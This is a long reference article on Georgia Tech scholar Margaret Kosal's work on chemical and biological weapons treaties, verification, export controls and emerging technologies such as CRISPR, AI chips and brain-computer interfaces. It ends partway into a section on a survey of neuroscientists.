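# Margaret Kosal on arms control and the governance of dual-use emerging technologies

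## Kosal's work and the treaties and controls she writes about

Margaret E. Kosal is an American chemist and scholar of international security at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. She writes about weapons of mass destruction and about emerging technologies, whose capabilities and uses are still developing, including nanotechnology, gene editing, devices that link brains to computers, and artificial intelligence. Most of these technologies are dual-use, with both peaceful and military or criminal applications. In much of her work, she examines how governments can restrain the harmful applications without losing the peaceful ones. Their tools include arms control, meaning agreements between states that limit or ban weapons, and nonproliferation, the effort to stop weapons and the means of making them from spreading to more states or groups.

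### From chemical sensors to security policy

Kosal earned her doctorate at the University of Illinois, where she built porous crystals out of porphyrins, the ring-shaped molecules that give blood its colour. *Taking the plunge*, an alumni profile (Peterson, 2007), dates the degree to 2001, but her own CV (Kosal, 2024) gives 2002. By then she had helped to found ChemSensing, a company that developed an "optoelectronic nose", a sensor with an array of dyes that changed colour on contact with a vapour, in a pattern that identified it. Kosal wanted to use the device to detect landmines and chemical and biological agents. The company settled on respiratory infections instead, and in 2003 she left for a fellowship at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, followed by a year at Stanford.

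Her early security research dealt with ordinary industrial chemistry. She reviewed the domestic terrorist attacks on American chemical facilities since the early 1960s and found that every one came from outside the plant. Federal policy at the time concentrated on sabotage by employees. She also thought insurgents in Iraq would eventually use roadside bombs to spread toxic chemicals. By the end of 2006, as Peterson recounts, they had begun adding chlorine to the bombs.

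From 2005 to 2007 Kosal was a science and technology adviser in the Pentagon office responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence. There she began working on nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the molecular scale. In January 2007 she chaired a workshop of 110 experts on its uses in chemical and biological defence, such as better sensors and vaccines that need no refrigeration. Her 2009 book on the subject also examined how an adversary might misuse nanotechnology. During her Pentagon years she was also executive secretary of an interagency working group on arms control technology that reported to the National Security Council.

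She moved to Georgia Tech in 2007. Her May 2024 CV lists her as an associate professor, but the university promoted her to full professor the following spring, according to Georgia Tech's *Honoring Faculty Promoted to the Highest Rank, Spring 2025* (2025). Her faculty page, Georgia Tech's *Margaret E. Kosal*, gives her title as Professor and Director of Graduate Studies. She approaches treaties from inside the American defence establishment, not as a disarmament campaigner. On her faculty page, she says she wants policy options that "enable US dominance and to limit the proliferation of unconventional weapons". She advised the Army's chief of staff in 2012–13, and in 2022 the Energy Department's Savannah River National Laboratory made her the first senior fellow of its new nonproliferation centre (SRNL, 2022).

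She has also advised the bodies that run or debate those treaties. In November 2009 she briefed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague on how nanotechnology can protect against chemical agents and why it is hard to keep from people who would misuse it, according to Georgia Tech's *Kosal briefs International Arms Control and Disarmament Organization* (2009). She wrote papers on verification for a biological weapons conference in 2011, joined an FBI working group on export control in 2016, and published an article on AI and global security in 2020. In December 2019 she spoke in Moscow on AI and strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first. She was there for Track II diplomacy, which consists of informal talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments. In October 2024 she sat on an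 OPCW experts' group that drafted recommendations for laws against chemical terrorism and proliferation, according to Georgia Tech's *Nunn School’s Kosal Joins NASEM Committee on Army’s Technological Preparedness* (2025).

Her most prominent committee role was as vice chair of a study of chemical terrorism that Congress ordered from the US National Academies, published in 2024. A report of that kind states what a whole committee could agree on, so its findings are not automatically hers. One of them even sits a little awkwardly with her earlier research: the committee worried about how little anyone can see of insider threats at chemical sites, the danger that her own count of past attacks had played down. (Both can be true. A threat can be absent from the record and still be poorly watched.)

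### A solvent with two uses

The OPCW applies the term dual-use to chemicals and equipment that have civilian uses but can also serve as weapons or help make them. Manufacturers used the solvent thiodiglycol, for example, to print textiles and to make photographic developer and ballpoint ink, but it is also an immediate precursor of sulfur mustard, the blister agent better known as mustard gas. In the 1980s, a manufacturer advertised thiodiglycol in a trade magazine under a headline that The Christian Science Monitor then borrowed for its own report, *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (1988).

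Both Iran and Iraq wanted thiodiglycol during their war. Time reported that Alcolac, a Baltimore company, agreed to plead guilty to breaking export laws after customs agents accused it of illegally shipping hundreds of tons of the chemical, which prosecutors believed had ended up in both countries. According to JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast*, an Iranian diplomat in Bonn had arranged three of the shipments in 1987 and 1988. The first two, totaling 90 tons, got through. Customs officers caught the third, of 120 tons, replaced the chemical with water and followed the drums.

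A chemist testing those drums could not have told whether the sale was legal, because that depended on who was buying and why. The same is true of equipment. *The trail to Samarra*, a Christian Science Monitor report that traced Iraq's suppliers, found that a pesticide plant needs only minor changes to produce nerve agent.

### The two conventions

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have, along with the plants that made them. Its drafters defined a chemical weapon by its purpose because a list of banned substances would have included many that industry needs, and a weapons chemist could have evaded it by inventing a new one. Under Article II, as published by the OPCW, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon "except where intended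 for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose. In practice, much depends on this second condition, because nobody can inspect an intention. For example, a few tonnes of thiodiglycol at a textile printer make sense, but several hundred tonnes in a country with hardly any textile industry do not.

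Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It covers any chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, yet a chlorine bomb is a chemical weapon. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, that family of chemicals wasn't listed either. Members added it the next year, but the attack was already illegal when it happened.

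The lists exist for verification, which means the declarations, inspections and analysis that others use to judge whether a state is complying with the treaty. They sort chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how industry uses them. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) places sulfur mustard in Schedule 1 and thiodiglycol in Schedule 2. A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers large plants that make organic chemicals not on any schedule. The treaty's Verification Annex sets the amounts at which its obligations begin.

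| Category | Example | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that opens a plant to routine inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sulfur mustard | 100 grams, for research or medical laboratories | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a choking agent also used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
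| Other facilities | Urea, a fertiliser | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Each government collects the figures from its own companies and sends them to the OPCW. In Britain the energy department, DESNZ, does this, and it tells firms that OPCW inspectors make initial and repeat visits around the world to check such declarations. The inspectors visit only some of the eligible plants each year. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, declared or not, though no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

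The ban therefore covers much more than the routine inspections do. A new nerve agent made by the gram in an undeclared laboratory is illegal from the first day, but it isn't declared, so inspectors have no reason to visit. This matters for emerging technologies because the treaty's definition already covers weapons that do not yet exist, while its monitoring follows the chemicals, quantities and types of plant that negotiators had in mind.

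The older Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, takes the same approach. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, nor the means of delivering them for hostile purposes. That wording covers pathogens designed in the future as well as known ones such as anthrax. The main article does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited in war, but BWC members agreed in 1996 that any use would also violate the convention.

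The BWC has none of the provisions in the table. It has no schedules, thresholds, inspectors or counterpart to the OPCW. Members have agreed to exchange yearly reports on facilities such as high-containment laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not file them, and nobody is responsible for checking those that arrive. A government with suspicions can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The contrast is sharpest for toxins, the poisons that living things produce, because both treaties ban them as weapons. Ricin, a toxin from the castor bean, is a Schedule 1 chemical and subject to all the reporting duties that follow, while the bacterium that causes plague is subject to none of them.

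### Export controls

Unlike treaties, which bind the states that join them, export controls apply to suppliers. A government publishes a list of goods, software and knowledge, and a company that wants to export a listed item must first apply for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials then judge whether the buyer is genuine and whether the goods might be diverted. Controls of this kind on chemicals date from 1984, when UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Some of the ingredients had come through legitimate trade. According to the Australia Group's own history, several countries introduced controls, but their rules differed and buyers began to look for ways around them, so Australia proposed that the exporting countries align their lists. The resulting group had 15 member countries in 1985 and now has 42, plus the European Union. It is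 an informal arrangement without a treaty, and each government uses its own law to apply the common lists, which cover materials and related equipment, technologies and knowledge. Members describe the measures as licensing requirements, not bans, and say they refuse an export only where they have a particular concern about diversion to chemical or biological weapons.

### Three disputes

Kosal's writing bears on three disputes about this machinery, and the rest of this reference follows them.

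One question is whether anybody can verify compliance once the technology is small, cheap and in civilian hands. Chemical inspectors can compare the tonnes declared with the tonnes they find. Biological work is harder to check because a biologist can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial, in the kind of fermenter that also makes vaccines, and destroy the evidence before inspectors arrive. Sceptics conclude that inspections would give false assurance. Defenders answer that inspections don't have to be certain to catch a cheat, as long as they make cheating riskier and harder to hide.

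People also disagree about whether controls on goods and knowledge still work when both are commercial and spread around the world. Customs officers could seize 120 tons of solvent, but they can't seize a published method or a downloaded program. Kosal addressed the problem in a February 2020 talk at the National Academies on techniques that cost little, work outside a laboratory and need no specialist training, according to Georgia Tech's *Margaret Kosal Gives Invited Talk at NASEM*. If a growing share of biology and chemistry fits that description, a licensing system built around a limited number of suppliers will catch less of what matters, though it may still slow down buyers who need industrial quantities.

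Governments have to make decisions about emerging technologies before anyone has misused them, so they rely on scenarios, and a frightening worst case can attract money and restrictions whether or not it is likely. Kosal ran a scenario exercise on nanotechnology that looked ahead to 2030, and in February 2024 she submitted a paper whose title refers to untangling threats from "hype" in the debate over AI and weapons of mass destruction. She doesn't advocate waiting for proof, either. When the chemical terrorism study came out that July, she warned against drifting into "a strategy of depending on us ‘being lucky’", in remarks carried by Georgia Tech's *Nunn School's Kosal Helps Lead National Academies Consensus Report on Chemical Terrorism* (2024). It is hard to say what evidence should lead a government to restrict a technology rather than just monitor it.

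## What she draws from the chemical and biological weapons conventions

Kosal set out her views on the BWC most directly in two short papers written in 2011, before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference. Members hold these conferences roughly every five years to decide whether the treaty needs strengthening. By 2011, they had been deadlocked over verification for a decade. They had agreed at a special conference in September 1994 to negotiate new measures, but the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 and the talks collapsed. Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, consider the two decades since then wasted.

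Her two papers appeared in an online discussion, the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), whose contributors disagreed in places. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that studies how treaties work in practice, called verification "a missing component" of the biological ban. Kosal also wanted verification, but she wrote that it was "not a goal unto itself" and was worth having if it helped to deter states and terrorists from acquiring biological weapons. She later prepared the project's concluding paper, but that is a summary of several people's views, so her own two papers are the better guide to hers.

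### What inspectors would look for

In her May 2011 paper, Kosal named two obstacles to verification, scope and structure, and remarked that they were "not the usual ones cited".

She used "scope" to mean the range of weapons that a verification system would try to cover. The system could concentrate on well-known pathogens such as anthrax, which she thought were arguably still the largest risk because the methods for weaponizing them date from the mid-twentieth century and have spread the furthest. But inspectors who checked only for these pathogens would cover a fraction of what the treaty bans.

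Chemical inspectors work from the CWC's schedules, which are lists of chemicals. Kosal doubted that a similar list would work for biological weapons, because publishing it would show cheaters what to avoid. She also asked how a biological protocol without a scientific advisory board like the OPCW's would avoid becoming "an artifact of, at best, late 20th Century microbiology and engineering".

Her objection to lists is a good one, but it doesn't show that they are useless. A cheat can also learn from the CWC's schedules what to avoid, but OPCW inspectors have overseen the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. A list can also push a cheat from proven weapons towards untested ones, which take time to develop and may fail. The case against lists is stronger for biological weapons. Amy Smithson, a nonproliferation specialist who took part in the same discussion, pointed out that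 scientists can alter a disease by genetic engineering and grow more of it from a small sample, so neither listing diseases nor counting them means much.

### Why she distrusts the nuclear model

Kosal's second obstacle is structure, meaning the kind of organisation that would do the work. Arms control offices developed around nuclear weapons, and she thought policymakers borrowed from them too readily. Her example was pathogen security, the policy of locking up dangerous organisms as if they were bomb material. Guarding highly enriched uranium makes sense because it doesn't occur in nature, is expensive to make and has few other uses, whereas most dangerous pathogens can be found in nature, are cheap to grow and have many legitimate uses in medicine and research.

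She concluded that an effective system would look more like "an intelligence agency than a traditional arms control office". Its inspectors would mostly have to weigh partial and ambiguous evidence rather than check declared amounts against measured ones. They would also have to say how uncertain their conclusions were and revise them as the technology changed.

The comparison raises a problem she left open. An intelligence agency answers to one government and keeps its sources secret, whereas a treaty body has to persuade nearly 190 governments, including the one under suspicion. In his contribution, Johannes Rath drew on the UN inspections of Iraq and complained that they had come to rely on national intelligence that was often biased and impossible to check. He preferred an impartial institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which concentrates on what states have declared.

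### What the inspections in Iraq proved

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and sent inspectors, first under UNSCOM and later under its successor, UNMOVIC. They required declarations, checked them, and made surprise visits to look for anything Iraq had left out. UNSCOM eventually forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. Rath added that Iraq did no new biological weapons research during the inspections, which he took as clear evidence that verification is worthwhile.

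In her September 2011 paper, Kosal accepted the observation but not all of the inference. Over the same years, Iraq was under sanctions that restricted even scientific publications, foreign aircraft patrolled its skies, its infrastructure was decaying, and it faced a threat of invasion. She thought all of these probably contributed, along with the inspections. She also argued that the inspectors had left enough doubt for the United States and its allies to act on in 2003, and that verification matters strategically only if it resolves such doubts before a war.

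She was right about the confounding causes. Her point about doubt is harder to assess, because American search teams found no biological weapons stockpile after the invasion. Better inspections may not have changed the decision to invade. Rath blamed the Security Council's original demand that Iraq declare everything, because no inspector can prove that a country has nothing left to declare. Smithson took a more favourable lesson from the same missions. In her *Statement of Amy E. Smithson* (2011) to the Review Conference that December, she said UNSCOM's inspectors had readily distinguished real civilian facilities from sites in the weapons programme. That is strong evidence against the view that biological inspections cannot work, although few countries would accept the access that a defeated Iraq had to give.

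Kosal observed that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had often worked best where strong deterrents were also in place, and she wanted biological verification to play a similar supporting role. She wrote that the BWC helps make these weapons disreputable, but that a norm alone doesn't deter anyone. Verification could do so if investigators could credibly establish who was responsible for an attack or a secret programme.

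VERTIC argued that even a detection rate below five percent can deter, provided that inspections are regular. Arithmetic partly supports this. If each visit independently had a five percent chance of exposing a hidden programme, twenty visits would have about a 64 percent chance of exposing it. But a government that has fooled one team has probably learned how to fool the next, so the true figure would be lower.

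### Industry and the rejected protocol

American officials opposed the protocol for two main reasons, both serious. Donald Mahley, the ambassador who rejected the draft in 2001, said it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". A drug company may spend ten years and a great deal of money developing one product, and a visitor may learn something valuable by seeing the production line. Governments have similar worries about biodefence laboratories, whose work is legal but could reveal weaknesses in a country's protection.

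The other reason was that inspections wouldn't detect cheating. The Bush administration called the BWC "inherently unverifiable". The Obama administration kept the policy, and in 2009 Ellen Tauscher, a senior State Department official, said a binding protocol would not achieve "meaningful verification or greater security". If that is correct, a protocol would give only the false assurance that sceptics fear.

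Kosal's two papers contain very little about companies. Smithson makes the case for involving industry. She worked with a group of veteran scientists from American pharmaceutical companies, who judged how well inspectors could spot activity that didn't fit a plant's stated purpose. Of the fourteen aspects of a site they considered, they expected inspections to be highly effective for seven, including supplies and the processing of finished material, and to have little effect for only one, procedures. They also thought inspectors could protect trade secrets, since drug plants already admit regulators who arrive unannounced and look wherever they like. Smithson's group gave the 2001 draft a "D" because it allowed too few inspectors and too little time.

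These were informed estimates, and the scientists wanted trial inspections to test them. Governments had already run some trials. According to VERTIC's account for the BioWeapons Prevention Project, American trials in 1995 and 1996 found that losing information was a problem, while British trials found that managed access could offset it. Under managed access, which the CWC also uses, the host may shield sensitive items as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. Careful procedures therefore seem able to meet most of the commercial objection. VERTIC noted that the Obama administration had stopped raising this objection and spoke instead of how fast the biological threat was changing.

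Kosal, like the United States in that later argument, thought that a protocol built on lists and fixed procedures would fall behind the science. Washington saw this as a reason not to negotiate, but Kosal wanted to design something different.

### Nanotechnology and gene editing

Kosal applied the same concern to nanotechnology in a book chapter, *Anticipating the biological proliferation threat of nanotechnology* (2013). She argued that the people responsible for the treaties had paid too little attention to nanotechnology's relevance to biological weapons, partly because its dangers were harder to picture than those of synthetic biology. Companies, universities and governments were developing the technology, and products were starting to leave the laboratory.

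She gave a concrete example of a gap in her September 2011 paper. Encapsulation, or enclosing a substance in a protective shell, dates back to the 1960s, yet she reported that neither export controls nor arms control regimes covered some forms of it that could be used to make weapons. But the BWC's ban doesn't depend on the technology, so a state that used encapsulation to make a biological weapon would still be breaking the treaty. The gap is that nobody has the job of looking for such a violation. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, supports this reading. It finds that the BWC's broad definition, based on intent, can cope with future technology, and that the treaty's weakness is the lack of verification, which results from intent being hard to prove.

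CRISPR is a tool for editing genes that is simpler and more precise than earlier methods. In *CRISPR and new genetic-engineering techniques* (2021), published in the Nonproliferation Review, Kosal asked whether weapons based on such tools could one day affect strategic stability as much as nuclear weapons do, and what that would mean for verification and monitoring.

Nuclear stability depends on each side knowing roughly what weapons the other has, being able to recognise an attack and identify the attacker, and keeping enough weapons after an attack to strike back. Biological weapons weaken most of these conditions. A state can hide a programme inside ordinary research, and an outbreak may look natural for weeks. The victim may never be certain who caused it, which makes the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent.

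Governments have begun to connect nuclear and biological weapons. Kosal cites the Pentagon's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept their nonproliferation commitments, even after a biological attack. It reserved the right to revise the promise if biological weapons became more dangerous. Under that policy, progress in gene editing could affect when the United States considers using nuclear weapons.

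This makes counting things less useful for verification and finding out who did what more useful. Kosal wrote in 2021 that attribution was "more than deserving of attention", which suggests that the credible attribution she had asked for ten years earlier was still some way off. She also counted defensive military work among the legitimate uses of dual-use equipment. An inspector would therefore have to distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant and also from a biodefence laboratory, which may resemble a weapons laboratory much more closely.

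But the analogy with nuclear weapons has limits, and in 2011 Kosal herself had warned against relying on it. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar whose work she cites, has argued that biological weapons make poor deterrents because states have to keep them secret. If he is right, these weapons are more likely to destabilize relations between rivals than to stabilize them.

### Tools and the skill to use them

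Kosal's concern about CRISPR and her 2011 remark that biological weapons were within reach of more and more people both depend on the assumption that better tools make misuse easier. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley dispute this. In a 2018 study of CRISPR, published in a journal that Kosal edited, they argued that skill and organisation limit misuse more than tools do. Much laboratory knowledge is tacit, so people have to learn it through practice and from colleagues rather than from written methods. A weapons programme also needs specialists from several fields to work together for years, usually in secret, which makes it harder to learn from outsiders.

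Some historical evidence suggests that biological weapons are hard to make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and plenty of time in the early 1990s, and its biological weapons still failed. The Soviet Union succeeded, but with a workforce of tens of thousands.

Kosal cites both the CRISPR study and Vogel's book on the social side of weapons development in her own article. The two positions also concern slightly different things, since a state can hire the people and build the organisation that a cult lacks, and the BWC is mainly a treaty about states. The objection most weakens claims about lone attackers, such as the claim Kosal repeated in 2011 from "a few accounts" that someone could make a biological weapon in a garage.

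If people and organisation are the bottleneck, then inspectors verifying compliance should also pay attention to who is working together, what they were trained to do and why a site needs them. Kosal's intelligence agency suits that work better than a list of equipment does. It is unclear how long the bottleneck will last. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in December 2026 that AI and biotechnology were making the means of developing biological weapons easier to obtain (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Access to the means is not the same as skill, but software that can guide a novice through a procedure would reduce the need for both.

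### What happens when a state breaks the ban

The CWC has inspectors, unlike the BWC, but states have still used chemical weapons. In *Article Review 114* (2019), Kosal reviewed a study of the Syrian civil war by Geoffrey Chapman, Hassan Elbahtimy and Susan Martin. They examined a nerve agent attack on Ghouta in August 2013 and the use of chlorine on the Hama plains in 2014. Syria joined the CWC between the two. They found that the weapons had limited military value and provoked a strong reaction abroad, so other governments had little reason to want them. On this view, the norm against chemical weapons would be in danger only if Syria had shown that they were worth using.

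Kosal praised the study but thought it didn't explain why states were turning to chemical weapons again if they are of so little use in battle. She pointed to two attacks that had nothing to do with a battlefield, the Novichok attack in Salisbury, which she attributed to Russia, and North Korea's killing of its leader's half-brother with the nerve agent VX in a Malaysian airport. She wondered whether Russia wanted to erode the international order and whether North Korea wanted to display its abilities and its control. She gave no evidence for either motive, but these possibilities do expose a weakness in the study, because a government that wants to frighten exiles won't be deterred by evidence that chlorine is of little use in capturing a town.

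She also thought violations harm the institution that polices the treaty, whether or not anyone copies them. At the CWC's review conference in November 2018, members argued over Syria and accused one another of politicising the OPCW. One delegate complained that the dispute was splitting members into "us" and "them". Britain replied that letting the OPCW name the perpetrators of chemical attacks was a way to restore the taboo, not to take sides.

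In 2011 Kosal had hoped that credible attribution would make verification a deterrent, but attribution later divided the OPCW's members. They had given the organisation the power to attribute attacks only a few months earlier, in a vote that Russia opposed. A body that can act by majority may be able to keep working despite such a quarrel. The current BWC negotiations work by consensus, so a single government that expects to be accused can block the whole package.

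### The negotiations in December 2026

BWC members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) partly attributes this to Russia's accusations that year that the United States and Ukraine were engaged in biological weapons activity. The treaty offered no trusted way to test such a charge. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised other governments to use the political opening and worry less about the proposal's details.

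The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and held two more sessions in 2026. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the talks for years, recorded in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that members had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, at least informally, by the end of the August session. That agreement is provisional, since no part is binding until every member accepts the full text. The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December and is due to end on the 11th. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

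The draft would create another working group, open to all members, to discuss verification, but it would not create inspections. In a United Nations transcript from August, the Dutch facilitator proposes that this group consider prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery. The facilitator kept the wording general to avoid prescribing what the experts should discuss. This avoids the narrow scope that Kosal warned about, but it also postpones the decision on scope. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) adds that members were still arguing over whether any arrangements could be "legally binding", a phrase that the United States had questioned. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

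The draft also provides for a scientific advisory mechanism, with independent experts and a yearly report to members. Kosal saw the need for something like this in 2011. If members adopt it and its reports change what they declare or inspect, that would support her view that a verification system can keep up with the science. If members ignore the reports, or the talks fail over trade sanctions and legal wording, the usual political obstacles will have mattered more than the two she put first.

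An agreement in December would still provide little evidence of whether inspections can catch a cheat. Several governments could test this by hiding a mock weapons programme in a working vaccine plant and sending in two teams, one with a fixed list of agents and equipment and the other free to follow any lead. If Kosal is right, the second team would do better. If the team with the list did just as well, her case against copying the chemical treaty would be weaker, and if neither team found anything, the result would support the Americans who rejected the protocol in 2001.

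## Export controls, research oversight and other ways to limit misuse

In addition to inspections, which look for existing weapons programmes, governments try to prevent new ones, mainly by licensing exports and overseeing research. Kosal has studied what scientists think of oversight and what small groups might do with cheap tools, but she has published little on export controls.

### What she has written about export controls

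Kosal's clearest statement on export controls is one sentence in a 2016 letter about gene editing, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Regulating Genetic Research and Applications*. She called it important to strengthen "the international regime to control transfers of dual-use materials and equipment". Just before that, she had argued that robust treaties reduce the risk of terrorism by closing legal routes to agents and precursors and by making it harder for terrorists to obtain a state's supplies through theft or deception.

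Materials and equipment are easier to control than methods, which a biologist can email to a colleague abroad. Kosal acknowledged in the letter that biotechnology research is highly transnational and that governing it without hindering it is "tough". She left open how far licensing should apply to the research itself.

Four years later, in *Emerging Life Sciences and Possible Threats to International Security* (2020), she argued that biosecurity needs "new models, not simple extrapolations" of older thinking about deterrence and nonproliferation. Her argument is compatible with the letter, since a government can keep licensing fermenters while it looks for new models, but it suggests she doesn't expect the existing controls to be enough.

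Kosal's involvement in wider work on export controls and proliferation does not show that she holds a stronger view. She wrote a paper on biotechnology for a 2021 collection by Ibata-Arens, Igata and colleagues, *21st Century Technologies, Geopolitics, and the US-Japan Alliance*, whose list of key findings describes export controls as "ineffective in practice" because officials increasingly struggle to tell military users from civilian ones. Those findings are the organisers' summary of ten panel discussions with more than 280 participants. According to her CV, Kosal also edited a book that year on diplomatic, informational, military and economic approaches to proliferation, but students wrote or co-wrote ten of its chapters. Her seat on the FBI's working group on export control shows only that she was involved.

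### When controls work

The case against export controls is strongest in biology. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argued that the controls suited nuclear technology during the Cold War because only the United States and its allies had it. The Soviet Union also had it, but was reluctant to share it. Biotechnology has spread much further. CSIS described very rapid growth in China and India at every stage from discovery to full-scale production, while few production sites remained in the United States. If Washington refuses a licence, the buyer may go to another seller.

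Governments also have no exact criteria for assessing emerging technologies or placing controls on them, and no single international framework, according to SIPRI (2019), a Swedish institute that studies arms and disarmament. Governments that act early will probably restrict a good deal of harmless work, but if they wait, the technology may already have spread.

Defenders of export controls can argue that the controls are useful even if they don't stop everyone. A buyer turned down by the main suppliers has to use front companies or learn to make the item, which takes time and can attract attention. Two of the thiodiglycol shipments to Iran in the 1980s got through, but the third led customs officers to the network, so the case gives some support to both critics and defenders.

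The effectiveness of export controls therefore depends largely on whether a weapon requires something that only a few suppliers can make. Kosal's 2011 contrast between enriched uranium and pathogens applies here too, because denying a buyer enriched uranium achieves much more than denying someone a bacterium that lives in the soil.

### AI chips as a test

Advanced AI chips ought to suit export controls well because few companies can make them, developers need thousands to train a large model, and officials can count them. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, though it has changed the terms several times. The analysis that follows is an inference from Kosal's reasoning about other technologies, not a position she has stated on these chips.

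By the criteria in Kosal's 2011 comparison, chips are scarce and expensive, like enriched uranium, but like pathogens they have many legitimate uses. Her objection to the nuclear model is therefore weaker for chips than for biology, but officials still have to find out who the users are and what they intend to do.

Officials also have to account for users who are in a different country from the chips. Chinese AI companies gained access to chips from the American firm Nvidia by renting time in data centres outside China. A licence that covers only the export of the chips does not restrict this. To control remote use, officials have to look at a data centre's customers, who can change long after the chips arrive. A shell company can rent computing power as easily as it can order solvent, and the rental involves no shipment for customs officers to track.

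There is some evidence that access to chips matters. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was not money but the bans on advanced chips. However, in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, only four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Such a small gap after more than two years of controls doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody knows how close Chinese companies would have come with unlimited chips, and for much of that time they could rent the chips they couldn't import.

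In a February 2020 talk, Kosal said that the state that develops a technology has an initial advantage, but that others learn over time to adapt it to their own purposes, according to a summary in the National Academies' *Emerging Technology Intersections and Partnerships for Counterproliferation* (2020). If AI follows that pattern, chip controls can delay China from gaining a capability but can't prevent it permanently. They also do nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

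### Brain-computer interfaces in the United States and China

In *Neurotechnology and international security* (2023), Kosal and Putney noted that the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, had identified brain-computer interfaces as candidates for export controls on countries like China. These devices let a brain communicate with something external, such as a prosthetic arm or a keyboard. Kosal and Putney took no position on the idea, but they doubted that the usual assumption behind export controls, that the restricting country is ahead, would hold for these devices. They predicted that China would be the first to adopt the technology widely, in both the commercial and military sectors.

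They reached that prediction by comparing the two countries on several indicators. Some measured the capacity to do research and sell products, and others concerned government, culture and national goals.

| Indicator | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget of the national brain research project | $6 billion, 2013–2025 | $1 billion, 2016–2030 |
| Main goals of that project | Basic research and medicine | Medicine and brain-machine technology |
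| Related patents filed since 2010 | 87,324 | 82,356 |
| Monkeys in research breeding colonies | 30,000–40,000 | About 300,000 |

The United States was ahead on money and market share. The authors thought China's advantages were a government that can mandate a technology, closer agreement between its brain project and its military, and a public less worried about personal data. They based the last point on national culture scores that researchers had derived from surveys, originally of IBM employees. They also cited an American poll in which 66 percent of respondents said they wouldn't want a device to enhance their brains.

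Neither country had adopted the devices widely enough to test the prediction directly, so Kosal and Putney looked at early use. They found media reports that state-owned Chinese companies running power plants and trains were using headsets to monitor whether workers were attentive or awake, and no similar reports from the United States. They took this as evidence that government and culture predict adoption better than research capacity does.

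The study draws a large conclusion from a few headsets. With only two countries, it can't separate the effect of culture from that of government or the other factors it lists. The headsets pick up noisy signals through the scalp, and the authors doubted how well they work. The monkeys matter mainly for surgically implanted devices, not headsets. Monitoring a train driver is also weak evidence of what an army will do. The authors warned that information from China was limited and possibly unreliable, and that more of it might change their conclusions. *Warfare at the speed of thought* (Gielas, 2025) reports that both countries were testing the technology in the field by August 2025.

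If the United States restricted exports of brain-computer interfaces, China could respond by withholding the research monkeys that American companies need to develop implants. American laboratories imported 60 to 80 percent of their research monkeys from China until it stopped exporting them in 2020 because of the pandemic.

Kosal and Putney were more concerned with who would write the rules. They thought the first country to adopt the devices might set the ethical norms for using them, including in war, and that people elsewhere might end up trusting a foreign manufacturer with their brain data. They found that no existing weapons treaty covers neurotechnology and were unsure whether one could cover it neatly. They called on governments to address the ethical and legal questions but did not propose a treaty or a licensing scheme.

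### What neuroscientists think of oversight

Without a treaty, much of the responsibility falls on researchers. Between July and December 2009, Kosal and Huang invited 1,990 researchers at American universities to complete an online survey about misuse and regulation. They received 209 substantive responses, a rate of about 11 percent, and reported the results in *Security implications and governance of cognitive neuroscience* (2015).

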